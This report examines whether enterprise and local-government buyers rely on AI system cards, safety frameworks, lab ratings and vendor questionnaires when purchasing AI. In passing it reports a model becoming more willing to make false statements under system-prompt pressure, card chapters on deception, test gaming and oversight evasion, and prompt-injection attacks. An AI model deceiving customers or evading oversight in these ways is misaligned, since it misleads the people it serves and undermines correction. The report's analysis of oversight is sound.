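# Whether enterprise buyers use system cards, safety frameworks and external lab ratings

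## The documents, the ratings and the steps of an AI purchase

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety test reports with their major AI models and maintain written policies on severe risks. Outside groups read this material and grade the companies. An enterprise buyer, meaning an organisation that buys AI for its own work or for its products, could use the documents and the grades when it chooses a supplier. If buyers favour developers that test and disclose more, safety work partly pays for itself. Otherwise, the pressure to do that work has to come from elsewhere, such as governments or the developers' own convictions.

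### Model cards

The model card is the oldest of these documents. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers release each trained model with a one- to two-page record. They objected that people had no way to learn about a model's systematic errors before using it. For example, commercial face recognition worked badly on darker-skinned women, and this came out only after companies had deployed it.

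The proposed card has nine parts: basic details of the model, intended use, factors (the groups of people and the conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The intended-use part also covers uses the developer did not have in mind, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. They wanted separate results for different groups, such as by age and skin type, because a single average can hide a failure for one of them.

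Buyers were among the intended readers from the start. The proposal lists seven kinds of reader, including organisations deciding whether to adopt a technology, and gives comparing candidate models as one purpose.

In practice, model cards are often incomplete. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) examined some 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found that the evaluation and limitations sections, which are roughly the ones a cautious buyer would want, were among those developers most often left empty. With frontier models, the problem is more that the information is spread across several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for the architecture and training data. Google DeepMind's cards also only summarize its safety evaluations, and the full results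 are in separate reports.

### System cards

The system card began as an extension of the model card. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes it as a disclosure about an entire AI system, which often consists of several models working together. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the finished product and not just in the model. All five authors work at Red Hat, a business software company. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users, among other things, how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see.

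OpenAI and Anthropic use the name differently, for a long report on the tests they ran on a new model before releasing it. Microsoft publishes similar content as "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly keeps to the term "model card". The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) notes that "system card" is not yet a standardised label. So a buyer who asks three suppliers for their system cards may get two different kinds of document, while the third supplier may not recognise the term because it has the same information under another name.

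Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a fair example of the frontier kind. (The two are the same model. Fable is the general release, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.) It runs to 212 pages, which its contents list divides like this:

| Part of the card | What it covers | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment assessment | Deception, gaming of tests, evasion of oversight, factual errors | 49 | 23% |
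| Capabilities | Scores on coding, science, office and medical tasks | 40 | 19% |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | Catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons | 31 | 15% |
| Model welfare | The model's apparent preferences and distress | 27 | 13% |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | 18 | 8% |
| Cyber | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limits on it | 14 | 7% |
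| Agentic safety | Misuse of AI agents, and attacks on them | 13 | 6% |
| Cover, summary and contents | | 10 | 5% |
| Appendix | | 7 | 3% |
| Introduction | Training data, usage policy, outside testing | 3 | 1% |

Anthropic has already replaced this model with version 5.2, released on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new card seems to keep the old one's structure, at least for the first six chapters, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers in the same order.

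More than half of the September card (121 pages) consists of the chapters on alignment, catastrophic risk, cyber and model welfare. A company that wants software to summarise its contracts has no obvious use for most of that, but some of the card's findings are relevant to it. Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and more often complies when a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) tells it to make a false statement that seems low in harm. Anthropic also warns that its safety filters will block some harmless requests. It found this model to be its most robust so far on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a web page or file hijacks an AI agent. Anyone about to put the model in front of customers should want to know all of this, but the information is scattered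 through a very long document, and no heading in the contents list concerns the storage of customer data, outages or legal liability.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues make the best case that system cards are useful to buyers. They sort the contents of the cards into four kinds (model and data details, intended use, evaluation results, known limitations) and argue that the limitations are the most useful to an adopter. A company that knows where a system is weak can add its own controls, such as having a person check the output before anyone acts on it. This seems right, as long as someone at the company finds the limitations in the card.

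The obvious obstacle to reading system cards is their length. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the June 2026 card for Fable 5 had 319 pages. The reviewer reads these cards routinely but admits to skipping parts. OpenAI has partly addressed this by publishing a shorter safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model alongside the system card.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its system card in-house, with some contributions from outside testers. A system card is mainly a developer's account of its own product, and a buyer has to judge it as one.

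### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company-wide document that sets out how a developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, follows the usual approach of identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk, setting up tests to detect when a model reaches them, and preparing countermeasures in advance. These frameworks are typically ten to thirty pages long, much shorter than system cards.

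The research group METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards on deployed models and some form of accountability. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

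Few purchasing departments worry about those risks. The natural readers of the frameworks are governments, researchers and the developer's own staff. Cohere's framework is one partial exception, because it also covers insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, either of which could directly cause trouble for a customer. Most of the others would help a buyer only indirectly, as a sign of how carefully the company runs itself.

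### External lab ratings

Outsiders write the ratings. The two best known are the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gives each company letter grades, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives scores out of 100. Both are public, and both summarize a large amount of evidence in a form that a busy person can take in within a minute, which no system card can do.

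The ratings are based largely on the developers' own documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one component of its July 2025 index, records what seven companies reported about testing their models for dangerous abilities. For biological and chemical risks, the entry for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus lists more than ten evaluations and cites pages 88 to 103 of its system card, while the entry for DeepSeek's R1 is "None". A buyer who consults the index is therefore using system cards indirectly, through a specialist's reading of them. The index rates the developer's conduct, though, and a company with good conduct can still sell a product that suits the buyer badly.

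### Why developers publish

Publishing these cards began as a research norm. NTIA notes that developers often present their cards as following the 2018 proposal, though the cards vary widely in breadth and depth.

Governments then asked AI companies for further commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty have published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the signatories, lists six that have not, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices. At Seoul, Google had also promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations, yet Fortune reported in April 2025 that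 Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson had called the card "forthcoming" a week earlier.

Some of this now has legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to write a framework, comply with it and post it on their websites. In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, commit to defining measurable risk tiers for their models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes a compliance framework for both the California law and the EU code.

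Research custom, diplomacy and law are enough to explain why a 212-page card exists, so its existence isn't evidence that any buyer asked for it. Mitchell and colleagues did suggest that developers would gain by publishing cards, because better-informed users could pick the right model.

### The steps of a purchase

A larger AI purchase tends to go through six steps, though organisations differ, and a small team with a company credit card can skip nearly all of them.

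1. Need. Someone wants AI for a task, such as drafting replies to customers. There is little reason to open a system card yet, though the intended-use part of a model card could already rule a model out.
2. Shortlist. Staff collect a few names from existing suppliers, benchmarks, colleagues and reputation. An external rating fits best here, since it compares companies and takes almost no time to read.
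3. Trial. Staff try the product on their own work. A system card could help them decide what to probe: if the developer admits to a weakness with misleading instructions, testers can write some. The trial is also the card's main competitor, because a buyer will reasonably trust results on its own files over a developer's benchmark.
4. Vendor review. Security, legal, privacy and purchasing staff check the supplier, normally with a questionnaire and a request for security attestations (auditors' reports or certificates on a supplier's controls, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001). Someone is already gathering documents at this point, so asking for one more costs very little.
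5. Contract. The two sides settle price, data handling and liability. A buyer could ask for an updated card with every new model, or for notice when the developer changes its framework.
6. Renewal. The buyer decides whether to stay. By then the model has probably changed. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, so a buyer who signed a one-year contract in June had two further cards to read within five months.

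How useful a safety document is at any of these steps depends on how the buyer gets the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* product page lists Fable 5 as available on an enterprise plan, on Anthropic's own platform, and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. A buyer who deals with Anthropic directly can question the people who wrote the system card, but one who goes through a cloud platform may contract with the cloud company instead. That company did not run the tests, and it may have passed the buyer's vendor review years ago for unrelated reasons.

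The third route is to buy software with a model built into it, such as a customer-service package. The buyer may not know which model the software uses, and the software company can change the model.

The developer's card also describes a model less accurately as other companies build it into products. When Anthropic tested its model on claude.ai, its own chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. A software company that builds on the same model writes its own system prompt and may connect the model to tools and data that Anthropic never tested with it. The AI Research Center concludes that a model card can support a decision to reuse a model, but a decision to acquire an assembled application needs a card for that application. For much business software, only the software company can write that card.

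### Five levels of use

Whether buyers use system cards depends on what counts as use, which can be weak or strong. A purchasing officer who ticks a box marked "model card received" has used the card in some sense. It helps to separate five levels of use.

| Level | What the buyer does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Asks a supplier for the document or rating | A questionnaire, tender or contract clause that names it |
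| Opened | Reads at least part of it | Download records, notes with page references, a reviewer's own account |
| Understood | Grasps what a finding means for the planned use | A memo that restates the finding correctly and connects it to that use |
| Compared across suppliers | Sets the same item side by side for two or more suppliers | A scoring sheet or memo that covers each of them |
| Decisive | Changes the supplier, the deployment or the terms because of it | A rejected supplier, a restricted use or an added clause, with the reason on record |

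A general statement that safety matters, of the kind people give in surveys, shows none of the five.

Each level in the table is usually harder to reach than the one above it, but an organisation can skip levels. It can demand a document from every supplier without reading any of them. It can also reach the last level without reading anything, if it drops a supplier over a poor grade that somebody mentioned in a meeting. Comparison is hard even for a diligent buyer, because two cards could have no items in common. NTIA found that cards differ so much in content that readers struggle to compare models, or even to tell whether a developer left something out on purpose.

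Decisive use matters most for developers' incentives and is the easiest level of use to misidentify. A document is decisive only if the company would have chosen differently without it. If a reviewer reads a system card, finds it reassuring and approves a supplier that the company had already settled on, the card may have contributed only a paragraph for the file. An organisation's records seldom show directly whether a document changed the choice.

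Statistics can sometimes substitute for the missing record. Liang and colleagues found that model cards had a "moderate effect" on how often people downloaded models from Hugging Face, which suggests that documentation can shift choices. The finding may not carry over well to enterprise purchases. On Hugging Face, the card is the model's front page, so every visitor to that page opens it, and most downloads are free and need no contract. An enterprise buyer has to look for the card, and may already have settled on a model through the shortlist and trial by the time a reviewer finds it.

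## What corporate vendor reviews ask for

Vendor reviewers mostly don't ask for model cards, according to the most direct evidence, which comes from a single half-day workshop in Britain. The standard questionnaires that companies send to suppliers fit that conclusion, with a few exceptions.

### The techUK workshop

techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) presents the findings of a workshop that techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, held in March 2026. AI suppliers, procurement staff, lawyers, risk managers, consultants and policy people met to work out which questions help an organisation judge an AI product. Among much else, they concluded that model cards are "rarely requested", largely because most procurement professionals don't yet have the knowledge to interpret them.

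This judgement comes from a workshop discussion, not a sample, and techUK's summary doesn't give a figure for "rarely" or the attendance. Still, the claim that requests are rare deserves more trust than the reason given for it. The suppliers at the workshop know how often customers ask them for a card, but it is much harder for them to know why other customers don't ask. Some participants also had a stake in the answer. T3, a consultancy that presented at the workshop, sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits from ignorance among buyers.

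techUK's members have interests too, since many of them sell technology. But the workshop also concluded that suppliers' disclosures are largely inadequate and that buyers lack the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand more. An association that wanted to flatter its members would have left that out.

The finding is about model cards. The summary doesn't mention system cards, frontier safety frameworks or external lab ratings, though purchasing staff who skip a two-page model card probably don't ask for a 212-page system card.

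Companies sometimes start using an AI model without a vendor review in which they could request its system card. According to techUK, suppliers regularly switch on AI features in products that a customer already has under contract, in some cases without the customer knowing.

### What SOC 2 and the ISO certificates cover

The documents that reviewers do routinely collect are security attestations, and three of them matter most for AI suppliers.

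In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The supplier describes its system and its controls, such as limits on who can log in to the servers and rules on who has to approve a change to the code. The institute's criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, and the supplier chooses which others to include. The auditor then tests the controls against the criteria that apply. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

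An ISO 27001 certificate covers how the supplier manages information security, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. A certification body examines these, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and comes back every year for a smaller audit. The supplier decides which of the standard's listed controls apply to it and has to justify leaving any out. The customer usually sees only the certificate, which is much less informative than a SOC 2 report. EY CertifyPoint (2025), which certified the information security management of Google's advertising business, warns on the certificate that it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

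ISO 42001, from 2023, applies the same method to AI. To be certified, a company must have an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and keep those assessments up to date. Of the three, this comes closest to the subject of a system card. But the auditor checks that the company runs the process, and doesn't test the model or set a limit on how often it may fail. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two developers could accept very different levels of risk and both pass. Participants in the techUK workshop seem to have run into the same problem, because they wanted certification of individual products, as distinct from accreditation of the organisations that make them.

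Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 attestations for their main business products. Anthropic lists all three, including both types of SOC 2 report, for its commercial services, which include Claude for Work and its API. Google Cloud lists them for Gemini for Google Cloud, along with about a dozen others. OpenAI has SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 for its API and business products, and ISO 42001 for its consumer and business products and models. Each attestation covers only particular products, so a reviewer has to check that it includes the one the company is buying. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of three audit programmes cover each of eight enterprise products.

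OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report runs from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 and covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It omits processing integrity, the only one of the five SOC 2 categories about whether a system's processing is complete and accurate. Including it might not help much, because an auditor would check that the system processes data as its makers specified, and nobody specifies every sentence a language model should write.

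A reviewer who collects all three attestations learns a good deal about how the supplier protects data, but nothing about whether the model makes things up. The attestations also don't help much in choosing between the three leading developers, who all have them. A small AI company may lose a sale because it lacks a SOC 2 report, but a buyer deciding between Claude and Gemini has to find some other reason to choose one.

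The attestations also stay current for longer than system cards. OpenAI's report covers a full year and concerns the company's controls, so it doesn't go out of date whenever a new model appears.

### The AI questions in standard questionnaires

The clearest request for a model or system card comes from an unusual buyer, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that goes to court over discrimination and privacy. In the third of 53 questions in its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), the ACLU asks whether the product has a model card, datasheet, system card or similar documentation, and links to the 2018 paper that proposed model cards. A supplier must send a copy of any such document or, if it has none, explain why and describe the system, including how people should not use it.

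ACLU also requests any information the supplier has on accuracy, fabricated output and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave). It asks whether the supplier changed anything as a result of its bias tests, which is a good way to find out if the tests were serious. The form has no questions about biological weapons, loss of control, a frontier safety framework or an external lab rating. This is the request level of use, but ACLU seems to intend to go further, since each answer has a column beside it for ACLU's own notes and the completed form goes to an internal working group on generative AI. Few companies have such a group, especially one so familiar with the research on algorithmic bias.

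Ordinary companies often use a standard questionnaire, so that suppliers don't have to answer a different one for each customer. ProcessUnity, which sells software for managing supplier risk, added eight AI questions to its standard assessment in March 2026. They cover logs of model versions, data retention, access rights, policies on ethical use, records of human review, incident response, security patches and input filtering. They don't include a request for a model card or system card, or a question about whether the model's output is accurate.

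American universities have their own questionnaire, the HECVAT. EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* page describes it as a way for companies to set out their security, privacy, accessibility and compliance in one place. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide by a company that sells software for handling the questionnaire, counts 321 questions in the current version, including 32 about AI and 69 about privacy. The AI questions apply only if the supplier uses AI or plans to within a year. They include whether the supplier can turn the AI features off quickly, whether it trains models on what users type, and whether it can remove sensitive data from a training set. A system card answers few of these questions. The topics in SaltyCloud's guide don't include system cards or safety frameworks.

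The University of Massachusetts requires a HECVAT from every supplier of a product that includes AI or machine learning, whatever the product does.

The best-known questionnaire for companies in general is the SIG, from the industry group Shared Assessments, which says that thousands of organisations use it. *2026 SIG Workbook* (2025), Shared Assessments' announcement of the latest edition, reports that the questionnaire now refers to ISO 42001, but doesn't mention model cards or system cards. Shared Assessments suggests that this reference will let organisations assess a supplier's AI for fairness, transparency and accountability, which is a lot to expect from a management standard.

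The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that writes security standards for cloud services, is more specific about model cards. Its AI Controls Matrix lists practices that AI suppliers and customers should follow. Version 1.1 has 247 of them in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Three of these practices concern a model's documentation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to sample the developer's model cards, check that they are complete, accurate and consistent, and then check that each "Model/System Card" matches the model as built. It also tells them to obtain SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports where they exist, and to confirm that these cover the systems on which the developer trains its models.

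Three controls out of 247 is a small share. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a list of control titles from a slightly earlier version, has 21 titles on encryption and key management alone, and none that refers to a frontier safety framework or to catastrophic risk.

The matrix comes with a questionnaire for suppliers, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which turns each control into a question about the supplier's own practice. The alliance's example is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and suppliers have space to justify their answer and give evidence. The control on documentation becomes a question about whether the developer has a process for writing model cards, so a buyer may receive a yes without ever opening a model card.

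In October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened a tier in its public registry where developers can publish their answers to the AI questionnaire. In November 2026, the alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) page still showed only the general cloud-security questionnaire. OpenAI may well send the AI version to customers privately. But if many large customers had been insisting on it, publishing it once would have saved work for both OpenAI and its customers.

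HITRUST, which runs a security certification common in American health care, goes further. Its framework requires companies that build their own models to confirm, through reviews, tests or audits, that each of those models has a published model card with the required contents. An assessor then examines the evidence. If requirements like this become common, model cards could influence purchases through certification, and most buyers would rely on the cards without reading them.

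At least one guide treats the model card as a substitute for asking more questions. GovRAMP, which runs a cloud-security programme for American state and local governments, suggests that buyers request documents a supplier may already have, such as a published model card or an ISO 42001 certificate.

The alliance's matrix also gives buyers duties. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) requires the auditor to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its suppliers' audits, and that it has a procedure for requesting and reviewing documents on how those suppliers develop their models. If the techUK workshop was right about procurement staff, many companies would fail the second check.

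### What surveys count

Existing figures don't measure how common any of this is. A good survey could, if it asked people whether they had read a system card and whether it had changed a decision.

State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, an unsigned summary, reports a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations and credits it to Ethisphere (an ethics-ratings company), SpeakUp (a maker of whistleblowing software) and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three sell help with compliance, so they gain when companies feel behind on it. In the survey, 15% of organisations had AI clauses in their codes of conduct for suppliers, and 14% had audited at least half of their suppliers. The headline figure, that 85% lack adequate AI safeguards for suppliers, appears to be the share without those clauses.

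Neither an AI clause nor an audit shows whether a company reads system cards. A company can add a sentence about responsible AI to its code of conduct without opening any of the developer's documents. Audits take much more work than reading a card, so readership could be higher than the 14%.

SaltyCloud reports that 63% of universities consider AI products in procurement or plan to, though a university could count toward that figure by adding one question to a form. It also reports that 63% have no formal process for managing the risks of outside suppliers. This second figure may matter more here, because no one at those universities has the job of asking for a system card.

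Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the technology research firm The Futurum Group, made the claim most at odds with the techUK finding. He told CIO Dive that large enterprises "already favor vendors" that can demonstrate disciplined testing and red-teaming before release. Hinchcliffe advises such companies and could be right about the biggest of them. But he gave no figures in his emailed comment, and a supplier can demonstrate its testing in a sales meeting as easily as in a system card. Buyers can also favour such suppliers in general and still choose on price.

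### An invented example: an insurer's ten questions

A hypothetical insurer wants to buy an AI assistant directly from a frontier developer to read claim files and draft letters to policyholders. Its questions for the developer are also invented, but they roughly follow the categories in *Generative AI Vendor Evaluation & Qualitative Risk Assessment*, a questionnaire from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's organisation for sharing information about security threats. The questionnaire covers data privacy, model validation, security, integration, subcontractors and legal matters.

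| The insurer's question | Best place to find the answer | What the developer's safety documents add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the supplier manage AI risk in an organised way? | ISO 42001 certificate | The frontier safety framework, for the most severe risks only |
| 2. Will it train models on our claim files? | Contract | Nothing |
| 3. When does it delete the files, and who can open them before then? | Contract, with the SOC 2 report as a check | Nothing |
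| 4. How often does the assistant get a fact in a file wrong? | The insurer's own trial | Error rates in the system card, from other material |
| 5. Does it treat similar claimants differently? | The insurer's own trial | Any bias tests in the system card, from other tasks |
| 6. Will we hear before the model changes? | Contract | A new system card, once the new model is out |
| 7. Does the supplier control access, encryption and backups? | SOC 2 report | Little |
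| 8. Can text hidden in a claimant's document hijack the assistant? | System card, then a trial | Results for exactly this kind of attack |
| 9. Which other companies handle our data? | The supplier's list of subcontractors | Nothing |
| 10. Who pays if a wrong letter costs a customer money? | Contract | Nothing |

The system card is the best source for one of the ten questions and helps somewhat with three more. The frontier safety framework helps slightly with one. No external lab rating answers any of the questions, although a good grade might reassure a buyer about the first.

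The score depends on which questions are included. If the assistant is later allowed to approve payments on its own, the insurer will want to know whether the model hides its mistakes or works around limits that people set for it. The longest chapter of Anthropic's September card, on alignment, covers this kind of behavior.

Reading the card could also lead a reviewer to ask something that isn't on the questionnaire, which covers only the questions somebody already thought of. Anthropic found that its September model had become more likely to make a false statement that seems low in harm when the system prompt tells it to. If the insurer's system prompt said "always reassure customers that we are working on their claim", the assistant might tell a customer that a colleague is handling a claim nobody has looked at for six weeks. A reviewer who had read the card might catch that instruction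 before launch.

### Why reviewers seldom ask

The workshop's explanation, lack of expertise, is partly right. A report on AI assurance by CETaS (2024), a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, includes a section on the skills needed to review system cards. A purchasing officer can't easily tell whether a score on a prompt-injection benchmark is good. But SOC 2 reports are technical too, and reviewers ask for them constantly. Unlike a system card, a SOC 2 report includes an auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked, so an officer who can't judge the tests can still read a professional's assessment of them.

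State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated one of its own models a critical cyber risk using its own framework, benchmark and evaluation. The article contends that no other assurance claim in enterprise software works that way. RockCyber's *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026), a consultant's guide for buyers, groups model cards with policy PDFs as "a claim about a claim" and advises buyers to insist on evidence that an outsider can inspect.

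This argument is weakened by the fact that companies routinely accept unaudited claims from suppliers. Suppliers fill in the HECVAT themselves, and OpenAI's registry entry is also a self-assessment. If reviewers rejected any document without an auditor's signature, they would have to reject most of their questionnaires.

A completed questionnaire, unlike a model card, contains answers the supplier gave to a particular customer. The customer chose the questions, can compare the replies with another supplier's, and may be able to write them into the contract. tianpan.co's *The Model Card Your Procurement Team Treated Like a Datasheet* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the model card as originally "a research norm, not a vendor representation". A card's intended-use section describes the uses for which its authors had considered the model's behaviour, but it doesn't commit the supplier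 to providing that behaviour, so a lawyer who wants a binding commitment will look elsewhere.

Length is more likely to stop reviewers from finishing a system card than from requesting one. At two minutes a page, Anthropic's September card takes about seven hours to read, and hardly any reviewer has that long for one attachment. But techUK found that people don't ask for model cards either, and those are often short, though some participants may have used "model card" loosely for the longer kind.

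Whether buyers use system cards probably depends most on how well the cards fit the buyers' own risks. Six of the insurer's ten questions are about data, the supplier's internal controls or the contract. Even a better-trained reviewer with a shorter, audited card would have to look elsewhere for those answers. The questionnaires also fit this explanation. ACLU, for which bias and fabricated output are central concerns, requests a card most firmly. ProcessUnity, whose questions are mostly about ordinary security and record-keeping, doesn't request one. If poor fit is the main obstacle, training procurement staff will raise readership only a little, but it might rise a lot if AI agents gain more power inside companies.

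A buyer's own trial can replace the capability chapter of a system card quite well, but it is a poor substitute for the safety chapters. The insurer can run the assistant on 200 old claim files and have experienced staff mark the letters it writes. But such a trial could easily miss rare failures. If the assistant makes a serious mistake in one letter per thousand, a trial of 200 letters has about an 82% chance of including no such mistake. Old claim files are also unlikely to contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A buyer whose trial went smoothly may overlook these gaps.

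Brand is the other obvious substitute, and the hardest to measure. A reviewer may reason that somebody would have noticed if a developer as prominent as Google had a dangerous product. This reasoning has some basis, since outsiders do study these models closely. Anthropic tells investors that its reputation for safety attracts businesses. However, a separate techUK study of tendering, which was not specific to AI, found that suppliers believe reputation and references give them an advantage, while buyers rarely take up references or award marks for them. Formal marks could easily miss the effect of brand, because reputation matters most when buyers draw up the shortlist, before any scoring. By the time the vendor review begins, the reviewer is usually deciding whether to approve a supplier that somebody else has already picked.

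## Local governments and the GovAI FactSheet

Local governments in the United States ask suppliers more about the AI itself than most companies do. Hundreds of public agencies belong to the GovAI Coalition, which has a standard form, the AI FactSheet, for suppliers to fill in before a sale. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed the completed forms and interviewed people who write and read them. No other study comes as close to showing how buyers use such a document.

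### The coalition and its form

According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page, the coalition began because companies hesitated to answer when staff in San José, California, asked them in 2023 about privacy and their use of data. Other governments had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met that November, and in March 2024 the coalition published the FactSheet along with template policies. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, and San José's city council voted to make it an independent nonprofit, as Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reports.

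The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is two pages long when blank and has 23 open-ended questions, by the researchers' count. It asks what the system is for, what data the supplier trained it on, and whether the supplier obtained all of that data legally. It also asks how well the system performs, what biases it has, and under what conditions it performs badly. The supplier must say whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency can see the results. The question on data protection asks for certifications such as SOC 2. No question concerns biological weapons or loss of control, but a frontier developer could link to its safety framework in its answer to the last question, on "responsible AI strategy".

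The GovAI FactSheet borrows from model cards, but buyers wrote its questions, so it ought to fit their needs better than a system card does.

The FactSheet is voluntary. In early planning slides, the GovAI Coalition proposed that members publicly state they expect the form from suppliers, with each agency deciding for itself whether to adopt it. Companies that join the coalition's vendor registry pledge to complete a FactSheet for any AI they intend to sell to government.

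It is unclear how many suppliers have completed the form. Kuehnert and colleagues say hundreds of suppliers use it, but they had only 39 completed FactSheets to study, all that the coalition had received by October 2025. In its slides, the GovAI Coalition (2024) reported a total of 37 in November 2024, against a 12-month goal of 100. If the two counts are comparable, the collection grew by two forms in eleven months. Suppliers may have sent others directly to agencies, so 39 is a minimum, but the registry clearly doesn't cover most of the AI on offer to cities.

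### How cities buy AI

Cities that have the form don't necessarily use it for every purchase. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). They held the interviews between December 2023 and June 2024, just as the coalition was starting up, and asked each employee to walk through how the city would buy an AI system. Three of the four people behind the FactSheet study also worked on this one.

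A formal tender is an obvious place to use the FactSheet, because the city publishes its requirements, suppliers send detailed proposals, and staff score them. In one city, ten evaluators gave each supplier between 1 and 15 points on every criterion, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. Some cities had added questions from the FactSheet to their tender documents, though most planned to use only the items they cared about.

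But Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without a tender. An employee can sign up for a free service or buy a cheap subscription on a city purchasing card. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. A city can also accept a donated system, or "piggyback" on a contract another government has negotiated. In these cases, the city often takes the supplier's terms as they are, and nobody sends a FactSheet. The conclusion is based on interviews, not a count of purchases, but it is plausible because cities set their spending thresholds long before capable chatbots were available for free.

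Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and low-cost tools. Even this review may miss AI features added to software a city already uses. Employees in several cities struggled to switch off such features in products they depended on, much as the techUK workshop found in Britain.

When cities did ask questions, suppliers often refused to answer. They cited intellectual property when declining to complete FactSheets, and some wouldn't tell a city whether they would train models on its data.

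### What suppliers wrote

The 39 FactSheets come from suppliers who agreed to answer. Kuehnert and colleagues scored them on intended use and its limits, governance, training data, and evaluation. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, that grades disclosure as minimal (1), partial (2) or substantive (3). Two researchers scored each form separately and then settled their disagreements.

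The researchers read the forms as experts because they doubted that purchasing staff knew enough to judge technical claims. The scores therefore measure how much an expert could learn from a FactSheet, and a typical purchasing officer would probably learn less.

Suppliers did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score. On training data, 22 forms earned the lowest score, ten the middle score and seven the top. On performance, no form earned the top score, and 21 reported no results at all. Of those, 18 mentioned some measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. (The paper's detailed discussion gives 21 as the number of lowest scores for performance, but its overview gives 22.)

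Some of the answers give almost no information. One supplier of a system that detects objects in city streets wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". By contrast, a company that sells a writing assistant earned the top score for stating that it trains on text from people with free accounts, after removing identifying details. With that information, a city can tell its staff not to use free accounts.

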